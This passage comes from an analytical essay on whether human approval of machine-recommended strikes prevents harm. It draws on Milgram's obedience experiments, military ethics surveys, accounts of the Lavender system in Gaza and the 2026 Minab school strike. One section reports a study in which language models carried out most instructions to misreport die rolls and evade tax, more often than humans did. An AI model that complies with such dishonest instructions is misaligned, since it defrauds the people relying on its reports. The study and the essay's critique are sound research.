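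Commanders in Wood's model often do not know what their soldiers are doing, but approval software can record who approved each target and how long the file was open. A commander who leaves these records unread or does nothing about them has less excuse for ignorance than an officer in Vietnam had.

### What the obedience experiments found

The best-known evidence on whether people will knowingly harm others under instruction comes from experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in Connecticut in 1961 and 1962. Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with research on memory. He instructed them to read out word pairs to a "learner" and give an electric shock for each mistake, raising the shock by 15 volts each time, up to 450. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. If a volunteer hesitated, an experimenter insisted that the session continue.

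Textbooks usually report that about 65 percent went all the way. That figure describes only the most famous versions. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, assembled the results of 21 variations with 740 participants, and found that 43.6 percent reached 450 volts overall. The rate depended enormously on the arrangement:

| Variation | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Volunteer read the words while another person gave the shocks | 37 of 40 |
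| Two other teachers urged the volunteer to go on | 29 of 40 |
| Standard version, with the learner audible in the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Volunteer held the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter left the room | 9 of 40 |
| Two other teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Volunteer chose the shock level | 1 of 40 |

The top row is the closest to an approval screen. The volunteer contributed to the harm but someone else pulled the lever, and only three of forty volunteers refused to continue to the end. The other 37 continued, compared with 25 in the standard version, but that comparison may overstate the effect of the indirect role. The volunteer in the top row also sat with two other teachers who cooperated, so a fairer comparison may be the 29 who continued when two others urged them on. A reviewer also does more than read out words. A strike that needs approval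 cannot go ahead without it, so the reviewer's role is somewhere between pulling the lever and sitting beside the person who does.

In the bottom row, nobody told the volunteers to raise the voltage, and almost none of them took it to the maximum. Most people in these experiments did not want to hurt the learner and did so only when someone else directed them to.

### How far to trust Milgram

*Milgram Revisited* (Smeulers, 2020) reviews findings from Milgram's archive at Yale that have damaged the experiments' reputation. The experimenter was supposed to use four fixed prompts, but tapes show him inventing new ones and at times leaving the room to pretend to consult the learner. Some of what looked like obedience was closer to giving in to bullying. Milgram also let about three-quarters of the participants believe for a time, in some cases for months, that the shocks had been real.

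Other participants may never have believed they were causing pain. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* draws on an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 variations, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than people who had doubts. Gina Perry, who helped reanalyse the data, makes a stronger claim in PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims*, that believers were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter.

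This reflects well on people, but it is less encouraging for remote approval. If people refuse more often when the victim's pain feels real to them, a reviewer who sees only a label and a score might behave more like the Milgram participants who doubted the pain was real. The reviewer knows there are real people in the house, but little on the screen makes them feel real.

Milgram's general result has held up better than the details. Smeulers notes that replications have mostly confirmed it, including one staged as a French television game show in 2010. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that 36 of the 40 people in the group closest to Milgram's design pressed all ten switches, although these went only to 150 volts.

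Why people comply is still disputed. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) names "engaged followership" as the leading explanation today. On this view, people do harm because they believe in the cause, which in Milgram's experiments was science, and not because they obey blindly. If that is right, the reviewers who believe most in the mission are the least likely to refuse, and an appeal to conscience may simply reinforce their approval.

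*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes another reanalysis, which complicates both theories. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 recorded sessions. For each shock, the teacher was supposed to complete five steps, such as announcing the voltage and reading out the correct answer. None of the fully obedient participants completed all five every time. They broke the procedure in 48.4 percent of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6 percent for those who eventually quit. Most often they read the next question over the learner's screams, which ensured another wrong answer and another shock. The experimenter rarely corrected them.

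The tapes do not show participants' motives, and stress alone might explain the lapses, but participants skipped the steps meant to justify each shock while continuing to give the shocks. Reviewers under pressure to approve could similarly skip steps in a review procedure while continuing to approve. An operator that wants to know whether its reviewers still exercise judgment might learn more from which steps they skip than from how many approvals they give.

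Protest is also a poor predictor of refusal. Matthew Hollander analysed recordings of more than a hundred of Milgram's participants and identified six ways they resisted the experimenter. ScienceBlog reports that those who finally complied used some of the same ones. A reviewer may likewise note a concern in the file and then press "approve".

### Orders and the feeling of responsibility

The neuroscientist Patrick Haggard told Scientific American that in designs like Milgram's it is hard to know whether participants are really deceived. Emilie Caspar, who has worked with Haggard, avoids this problem by using real shocks and real recipients. In one early experiment, participants judged the interval between pressing a key and hearing a tone. People tend to perceive this interval as shorter when they feel they caused the tone, and the participants judged it to be longer when they pressed the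 key under orders.

Later results are similar. Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, reports that people who send shocks on instruction feel less agency, less responsibility, less guilt and less empathy for the victim's pain than when they choose freely. Of about 800 volunteers Caspar had tested, only 27 disobeyed, 21 of them to spare the victim.

Volunteers come to a laboratory expecting to cooperate, and they may reasonably assume that a university wouldn't let them do serious harm, so the 3 percent figure can't be used to estimate how many officers would refuse an unlawful strike. The finding about responsibility seems more likely to apply to officers. It resembles the result in *Don't blame me*, where overseers without a meaningful choice felt less connected to a drone crash. A reviewer who is carrying out a superior's plan with a machine's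 recommendation may not feel the full responsibility that a manual assigns them.

### What soldiers say they would do

In 2006 a US Army team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq for a mental health report known as MHAT-IV. The anonymous survey also covered battlefield ethics. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About one in six in each group thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Fifty-five percent of soldiers and 40 percent of Marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

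Loyalty to comrades and fear of retaliation probably explain more of this silence than ignorance does. About 28 percent of soldiers and 31 percent of Marines said they had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, but people don't need training in the law of war to know that killing an innocent person is serious.

The survey recorded attitudes, and people may act better or worse than their answers suggest. Reporting a friend also differs from declining a target, and may well be harder. The figures matter most for what a reviewer can expect from others, since an officer in a unit like these who approves a bad strike may have a fair chance of no colleague who knows about it saying anything. The roboticist Ronald Arkin later cited the survey to argue that machines might behave more ethically than soldiers.

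The army responded with ethics training, and a 2011 *Lancet* study by Christopher Warner and colleagues suggests that it may have helped. A brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq received the training in the winter of 2007–08, through film clips and discussions led by their own leaders. The researchers surveyed 397 randomly chosen soldiers before the training and 421 about three months after it. The share willing to report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36 to 59 percent, and the share admitting to unnecessary damage to private property fell from 13.6 to 5 percent.

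These are large changes, but the study had no comparison brigade that didn't receive the training. Anything else that changed over those months could have contributed, such as the amount of fighting, which the researchers found was the strongest predictor of unethical conduct. The answers were also self-reports, and soldiers who had just sat through the training knew which answers their leaders wanted. The study can't show how much of the improvement in attitudes and admitted conduct the training caused, or whether it lasted.

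Even if the result is taken at face value, ethics courses may not fix R everywhere. When a sergeant or captain leads the discussion, soldiers learn what their superiors will tolerate as well as something about ethics. In Wood's terms, the training may have worked partly by moving the commanders from toleration towards prohibition. The same film clips could have no effect in a unit whose commander wants more strikes. Even after the training, about four in ten soldiers did not say they would report mistreatment.

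### Asking a machine to do it

AI changes what happens to R before a case ever reaches the reviewer, because it gives the people in charge a new way to ask for harm. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a small fraud. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned more cents for higher reported numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a simple program:

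- Of those who reported for themselves, about 95 percent were honest.
- Of those who had to write a rule for each roll, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2", about 75 percent asked for honest reports.
- Of those who chose a set of examples to train the program, about 50 percent chose the honest set.
- Of those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15 percent chose full accuracy.

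The results were almost the same in a second experiment, with people who had chosen to delegate. Köbis and colleagues attribute them to moral discomfort. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has to face the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. The payoffs were tiny and no one was noticeably harmed, so the percentages would surely differ for a decision to kill. But people must also be tempted to state a goal and not ask how the system reached it when the goal is, say, more targets or fewer paid claims.

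In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for a die-roll task in ordinary language, and the researchers gave these to 975 human agents and several language models. People asked for no more cheating from machines than from other people. Across this task and a similar one about evading tax, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the instructions that asked for full cheating, though they earned more by complying, while the models carried out roughly 60 to 95 percent. Telling the models not to cheat usually reduced their compliance, and the most effective wording was an explicit ban on misreporting the specific result, placed at the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about honesty had much less effect on most of the models.

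The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more. The comparison shows that an organisation staffed by people has many points where someone may refuse. Analysts who compile a target list by hand can each object to a name. When software compiles the list, those chances to object disappear, and the final reviewer has to make up for all of them.

The reviewer also has trouble noticing what the operator has asked for. If a commander loosens the criteria so that the system produces twice as many targets, each one still appears on the screen as a single recommendation that looks much like yesterday's. The commander can then say that a human approved every strike, and the reviewer can say that the system recommended it, so neither has to face everything they did together.

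### People who refused

Some people do refuse, as defenders of human control rightly point out. At My Lai, Private James Dursi stood still when Calley ordered the men to fire. When Meadlo urged him to shoot, Dursi shouted back that he couldn't and wouldn't. Specialist Ronald Grzesik testified that he had refused when Calley told him to "finish them off." Neither refusal saved the villagers, because others went on shooting, so in the model's terms R was high for these men but H was close to zero.

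Hugh Thompson, a warrant officer, had more success. He was flying a helicopter over the village when he saw wounded civilians and marked their positions with smoke so that soldiers could treat them. The soldiers killed them instead. He complained by radio, and his message reached the company's commander, but the killing continued. Thompson then landed between the soldiers and a group of Vietnamese hiding in a bunker, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they fired on the villagers. He stayed between them until other helicopters had taken the villagers out, and later returned to pull a living child from a ditch full of bodies.

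Kelman and Hamilton point out that Thompson ranked below Calley but was outside his chain of command. He also had a view of the whole scene, a crew who backed him, a radio link to officers above Calley, and guns. His courage was exceptional, but he would have achieved much less if all he could do was decline to shoot.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, rejected a computer's warning rather than a superior's order. On 26 September 1983, while he was on duty, the satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then several more, and the computer rated the information as highly reliable. Petrov reported it as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than a handful of missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

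Petrov is a good example of someone resisting automation bias, but a weaker example of someone defying an organisation that intends harm. No one in his chain of command wanted to start a nuclear war by mistake. He and his country would also have been among the victims, a risk that a reviewer approving a strike on strangers does not face.

The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, by the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp, uses the same incident to argue that armies should let people override autonomous weapons and encourage them to do so when necessary. It proposes penalties for unjustified overrides, but not for people who had good reason to act, whatever the outcome. That exemption is sensible. But apart from commanders' ordinary liability, the proposal includes no penalty for wrongly letting the machine proceed, so a cautious officer who weighed the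 two risks would leave it alone.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) defends human judgment and describes a decision he got wrong. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, and he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

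Ramos accepts that AI might have flagged contradictions in the information that day. He opposes letting it make the decision in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. In his view, soldiers infer intent from context, while machines only compare patterns. That may underrate what machines will be able to do, and his own story shows human judgment failing with every advantage. The better lesson from his story is about motive, since Ramos cared intensely about whom his men hit and expected to answer for it. His argument depends on the decision-maker being like him, and keeping a human in the decision does not guarantee that.

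### Whether an approval screen leaves room for refusal

In one respect, an approval screen gives a reviewer more power than Dursi had. At My Lai the other soldiers kept firing after he refused, but if a system really cannot act without approval, a single refusal stops the strike. This is the strongest argument for keeping a human in the loop, but the reviewer loses that power if the operator sends a declined target to other reviewers until someone approves it.

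Most of the other conditions that made refusal possible are weaker when reviewers work from a screen. Thompson and Dursi saw the people who were about to die. In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell from 25 in 40 to 12 when volunteers had to hold the learner's hand to the plate. A reviewer might watch hours of video of a family before deciding, and some drone crews come to know their targets this way, but a queue of map references gives a reviewer no such familiarity.

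People are also more likely to refuse when they see others refuse. In one of Milgram's experiments, only 4 of 40 volunteers continued to the end after two others had refused in front of them. Reviewers who work through separate queues may never learn that a colleague declined a similar target. If their screens show anything about colleagues, it is more likely to be how many cases each has cleared.

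Obedience also fell, to 9 in 40, when Milgram's experimenter left the room and could not see what the volunteers did. Distance from authority may help a reviewer less. A reviewer alone in a room may still feel watched by the commander who wants the strikes, because approval software can record every refusal and pass it to the commander the same day.

Finally, Thompson had more options than most reviewers do. He could leave his assigned task, call officers outside Calley's chain of command and protect the victims himself. A reviewer who comes to believe that the whole target list is wrong can usually only decline the case on the screen, and then the next one appears.

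## How rules and rewards shaped strike approval in Gaza

With one case following another on the screen, a reviewer has to decide how closely to look at each. A simple model shows how an organisation's rules and rewards can affect that decision. Take a reviewer who cares only about personal cost. Let p be the share of recommendations that are bad, q the chance that someone punishes a wrongful approval, L the punishment and c the cost of checking. If a check always exposes a bad recommendation, and the reviewer then refuses it, checking is worthwhile when

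p × q × L > c.

Suppose that one recommendation in ten is bad, and that being punished is 200 times as bad for the reviewer as doing a check. Then checking is in the reviewer's own interest only if he expects superiors to punish more than 5 percent of wrongful approvals. If he expects them to punish fewer, he does better, in this narrow sense, by approving everything unread. More accurate software further weakens the motive to check. If only one recommendation in a hundred is bad, he has to expect punishment for more than 50 percent of wrongful approvals before checking is worthwhile for him.

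This model separates the size of the punishment from its likelihood, which the effort model of Holstein and colleagues does not do. The distinction matters because an army can have harsh penalties on paper and almost never impose them.

Most reviewers also care about the people they might harm, and many work for someone who wants quick results. Let v be the burden of a wrongful approval on the reviewer's conscience, and s the penalty for slowing the work with a check. Checking is then worthwhile when

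p × (q × L + v) > c + s.

If s is 10 and v is zero, the threshold for q rises from 5 to 15 percent. Raising v to 50 lowers the threshold to 10 percent, and once v exceeds 150, the reviewer checks even without any chance of punishment. But a commander can cancel the effect of conscience by penalizing delay heavily enough.

The model does not account for checks that miss the error, reviewers who find it but approve anyway, or people who act from habit, grief or loyalty without calculating anything. Its most serious omission for Gaza is that the operator writes the rules that define "wrongful". If those rules let an officer approve a strike that will probably kill fifteen civilians, no superior will punish the approval, so q is zero even in an army that enforces its rules strictly.

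### What officers said about Lavender

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel, killing up to 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. Israel began bombing Gaza the same day, and its officers used software to help find targets. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) describes that software most fully. For this investigation, the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and been directly involved in using AI to generate targets.

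By their account, a system called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller allied group. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak explains that the software receives data on a small number of confirmed militants and scores everyone else by their statistical resemblance to them. A 2021 book on such machines by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of traits that might count as suspicious, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

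Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target, so the length of the target list depended on their choice. At its peak, the list held 37,000 people. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that superiors shouted at his team for more targets, and that on days when the team ran out, it attacked at a lower threshold. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

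About two weeks into the war, according to the sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the system's selections by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without looking at the intelligence behind it. The 10 percent error rate matches p in the example above, but a single sample cannot establish the rate at every threshold, and p probably rose whenever officers lowered the threshold. The error rate also depends on who counts as Hamas. One source said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

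Before authorising a strike on a junior suspect, the only thing officers had to verify about his identity was that he was a man. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so the army assumed that a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, enough to hear whether a voice was male, and did dozens a day. At 20 seconds each, one officer could clear all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. B. said he had "zero added value as a human" except as a stamp of approval. The check would miss what he considered the most common error, in which a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or another man.

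Tracking programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior suspects, to save its expensive guided bombs, and that this usually meant destroying the whole house with everyone in it.

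The sources gave different figures for how many civilian deaths the army allowed. One said up to 20 for each junior suspect and another up to 15, while B. remembered the number falling from 15 to 5 and then rising again. The army several times authorised strikes on senior commanders that it expected to kill more than 100 civilians. By comparison, an American general told a US defence magazine in 2021 that the number of civilian deaths allowed for a low-level commander in the campaign against ISIS was typically zero.

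Officers also disagreed about how long these practices lasted. One, A., said the policy of allowing a strike to kill up to 20 civilians lasted for most of his service. Another, E., said the mass bombing of junior suspects took place only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. If E. is right, the mass bombing was nearly over by the time the army, according to other sources, allowed officers to rely on Lavender. The casualty limits would then have contributed more than the software to the killing in those first weeks.

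Little in these accounts would have encouraged a reviewer to check targets. Superiors shouted for more of them, which raised the penalty for delay. Reviewers probably cared less than usual about the victims, since everyone there, B. said, had lost people on 7 October. He trusted a statistical system more than a grieving soldier, and said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made the killing easier. Another source thought verifying a junior militant was not worth an officer's time.

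### The orders behind the casualty limits

In December 2024 the New York Times traced the limits to an order from the military leadership. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024) draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped vet, approve or strike targets. Most of them were also anonymous, but the reporters reviewed dozens of military records and verified the orders with officers who knew their content.

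The order took effect at 1 p.m. on 7 October. It let mid-ranking officers strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk up to 20 civilians each time. The rules changed several times after that:

| Date | Limits on risk to civilians |
|---|---|
| Before the war | Often none; sometimes up to 5 per strike, rarely 10 or more |
| 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 per strike |
| 8 October 2023 | In addition, up to 500 a day across all strikes in Gaza |
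| 10 October 2023 | No daily limit |
| 5 November 2023 | Special permission to risk more than 10 when striking low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat |
| Late January 2024 | Special permission for nearly all strikes risking more than 10, except those on the most senior commanders |

Military officials described the daily limit as a precaution. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might have taken it for a quota.

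The army had twice tried to kill Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In 2014 it telephoned two of his neighbours and then dropped a small warning projectile on the house, and everyone escaped, including him. The order of 7 October made such warning shots optional. Three days later a one-ton bomb hit his siblings' home without any warning, killing him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old boy. That was about as many deaths as the order allowed officers to risk. The military confirmed that it had been targeting a member of Islamic Jihad but gave no further details, so it is unclear how many deaths the officers expected.

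Even officers who wanted to respect the limit often had only a rough idea of who was inside a building. Seventeen soldiers and officials said that officers routinely relied on a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with prewar levels. If half the phones in a sector were gone, officers typically assumed that half the residents of each building had left. On 16 November 2023, a strike hit the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City, in an area that most people had left. Officers using the model would have estimated that the house held a handful of people. Two surviving brothers said that 52 people were inside, many of them relatives who had moved in for shelter, and that at least 42 died. The military said it had been trying to destroy a tunnel.

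Officers could check more thoroughly by tracing the phones of a building's other known residents, but this could take more than an hour, and they were under intense pressure to find targets. The air force had used up much of its prewar list of vetted targets within days. Five officers told the Times that the military then encouraged many intelligence staff to propose a certain number of targets each day.

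Objections from inside the system had little effect at first. American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was dangerously inaccurate. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance to look for civilians, but internal assessments show little or no action for at least several weeks. In N × R × H terms, both groups noticed a problem and objected, but the organisation did not heed them.

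Eleven officers involved in target selection said reviews after a strike rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed. This keeps q close to zero whatever the penalties, because superiors can hardly discipline an officer for a bad estimate if nobody compares the estimate with the result. By the end of 2024, nobody had faced charges over the air campaign.

The demand for targets may have come from Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an essay that accuses Israel of genocide, Ben Daniel (2026) recounts a report in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth about a cabinet meeting some 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported 1,500 targets struck, and Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets, and Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets. This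 is one newspaper's version of a private conversation, but the army itself publicly reported the later increase, to 15,000 targets struck by 10 November.

### What the Israeli military disputes

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of this account. In a 2024 reply to the Guardian, the IDF described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people officers could attack. IDF directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful, and commanders to weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians. The military also says that Hamas places its fighters and weapons among civilians, including in homes and hospitals. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine partly agreed, but said that the army often chose to bomb suspects in homes where there was no military activity.

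The documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, revived the dispute in September 2026. Its directors describe interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers (Abraham and Szor, 2026). One said that in hundreds of cases he had known from sounds such as a television or a crying baby that a family was at home, and had cleared the bombing anyway. He explained, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." If his account is true, this was a failure of R, since he had already noticed the harm.

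The IDF responded that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served, and that only humans select and approve strikes. In a longer rebuttal on 1 October, it said that its directives had never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, and that AI had never independently selected targets (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*). The rebuttal also said that the interviewees mostly knew about the early intelligence work and not about the later approval of strikes. The military had earlier called the film's claim that it approved a strike risking 500 civilian deaths "completely false", according to Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026).

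Some of these denials are compatible with what the soldiers described. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male has formally made the selection, so it can be true that AI never selected a target independently. Similarly, permission to risk up to 20 civilians set a maximum, and officers were still supposed to judge whether the harm from a strike within that limit was proportionate. The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. The main disagreement is over whether officers judged proportionality. The IDF says they did so for every strike, whereas A. told +972 Magazine that in practice the principle of proportionality "did not exist".

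The IDF also told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. This denial is harder to accept, because Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI and data science discussed a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology, though it could not document when and where the military used such tools.

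The Times partly corroborated the claim that officers relied on Lavender alone. Three officers told Kingsley and colleagues that some units treated a man's presence on Lavender's list as enough to confirm him as a militant. Other units confirmed a man only after officers overheard him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. The military replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied solely on Lavender. In Wood's terms, the limit of 20 civilians was a policy, while uncritical use of the list may have been only a practice that some commanders tolerated.

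The 20-second figure has weaker support, because it rests on B.'s testimony and the Times reported nothing comparable. The film adds less independent support than its 24 witnesses might suggest, because Abraham worked on both the film and the original investigation and had already published some of the same testimony. The IDF's point about early stages is fair for officers who only gathered intelligence, but A. and B. both served in target operation rooms, and the Times spoke to people who approved strikes.

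In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* drew on a classified intelligence database whose existence the army confirmed. Middle East Eye reports that as of May 2025 the database listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's health ministry put the total number killed at around 53,000. By these figures, 83 percent of the dead were civilians. The calculation counts any fighter missing from the database as a civilian, but the ministry's total also omits people whose bodies were not recovered, including most of the Malaka family. The 83 percent figure covers the ground war as well as air strikes, so it cannot give an error rate for approvals, but it makes it hard to believe that the approval process kept civilian deaths low.

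The Israeli military told the Washington Post, in an article republished by the NZ Herald, that if anything its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made the process more accurate. Even if the tools reduced the harm from individual strikes, they could increase total deaths by making many more strikes possible. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the military used the tools more for speed than for accuracy.

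### When the rules permit the harm

A reviewer who caught every mistake Lavender made might still have prevented only a small part of the killing, though much of the argument over the software concerns mistakes, such as the wrong man or a borrowed phone. As an invented example, suppose that the software recommends bombing 1,000 houses, each containing one marked man and ten civilians, and that 100 of the marked men are not militants. Bombing all the houses kills 10,100 civilians, if nobody survives. A perfect reviewer refuses the 100 mistaken strikes, which saves 1,100 people if every refusal is respected. The reviewer correctly approves the other 900 strikes, because ten civilian deaths is below the limit of 20, and those strikes kill 9,000 civilians.

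In this example, N, R and H all equal 1 when measured against the operator's rules, yet the reviewer prevents only 11 percent of the civilian deaths. An auditor comparing the log with the rules would find nothing wrong. E. described the real rules similarly, telling +972 Magazine that there were regulations, "but they were just very lenient".

Lowering the limit to five would rule out every strike in the example, however careless the reviewers were. B.'s recollections suggest something like this briefly happened. When the limit fell from 15 to 5, he said, it became really difficult to attack, because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was home. The army then raised the limit again. The pace of bombing also fell after the army tightened its rules, from nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November 2023 to fewer than 2,500 a month between February and May 2024. That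 decline is weaker evidence, because the army was also trying to save ammunition and had already destroyed or damaged much of Gaza.

A defender of the 2023 rules could reply that the reviewers were right to approve these strikes. The laws of war forbid only those civilian deaths that are excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The senior officer who explained the order to the Times said that Israel's military leaders believed the country's existence was at stake. On that view, it was for commanders to decide whether such a high limit was necessary, and a reviewer who applied a personal limit instead would have been overstepping. A reviewer's approval does not settle whether commanders could lawfully set the limit so high, which is a question about the commanders' own liability.

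Ben Daniel raises a different problem, which is that the laws of war examine attacks one at a time. Each officer could judge that killing one militant was worth the lives of several neighbours without having to consider whether thousands of such judgments were acceptable together. For two days in October 2023, the army did limit the total to 500 civilians a day, but it then removed the limit. After that, the approval step had no fixed point at which the number of people already killed would count against the next strike.

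## How the Minab school came to be approved as a target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The building was on an American target list, although American policy puts schools off limits and there is no sign that anyone in the US chain of command wanted to hit one. In Gaza, by contrast, the Israeli army's own rules permitted many of the civilian deaths. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is known about how the school got on the list comes from unnamed officials.

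The fullest account of the morning is the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Saturday is a school day in Iran. Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40, and staff at the school in Minab phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who said their own father was on his way. About ten minutes after leaving with his son, he heard the explosions.

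Counts of the dead differ. By evening, doctors at the local hospital estimated that they had at least 108 bodies, but thought the true number was higher. Iranian state media reported about 150 deaths the next day and 168 soon afterwards. Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians in war, spent months checking names against public sources and identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, 26 of whom worked at the school. It puts the total between 157 and 168.

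Higher figures also circulate, all attributed to Iranian state media. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post report, gave at least 175. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) gave 168 children and 14 adults. CNN's breakdown may be a misunderstanding, because *Minab schoolchildren victims of 'two dirty bombs'* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, uses 168 for students and staff together.

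### How the school stayed on record as a naval base

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base still formed one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Air Force Times notes that the school also had a website and was active on social media.

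An American target database called MIDB still listed the school as a naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to MIDB, so the note never reached the people who develop targets. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the MIDB entry.

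In the model N × R × H, the reviewer notices a problem at the moment of approval. At Minab, an analyst in a different office noticed it about seven years earlier, when nobody had yet proposed a strike to approve or refuse. The knowledge was useful only if it reached whoever later had to decide, and no one seems to have been responsible for making sure it did.

### What the people who approved the target could have known

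Former military leaders interviewed in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said the base would have been a "deliberate target", meaning one chosen in advance. It probably came from a list that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, has built up over decades and that military lawyers examine. Human reviewers would normally have checked it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. This is the usual procedure, but what the reviewers of this target did is not public.

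A lawyer or officer who saw only the database entry would have had little reason to object. Comparing a recent satellite image with an old one would have revealed the new walls, and an internet search would have turned up the school. Accounts differ on the age of the military's imagery. Some of the targeting data was about a decade old, according to Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), but The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If the imagery was seven years old, it would already have shown a playground, and the reviewers missed it.

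More reviewers would not have helped much if they all relied on the same entry. If three hypothetical reviewers each had a 60 percent chance of catching an error and used independent sources, all three would miss it only 6.4 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they all read the same false entry and looked no further, they would all miss the error, and the file would show three approvals instead of one.

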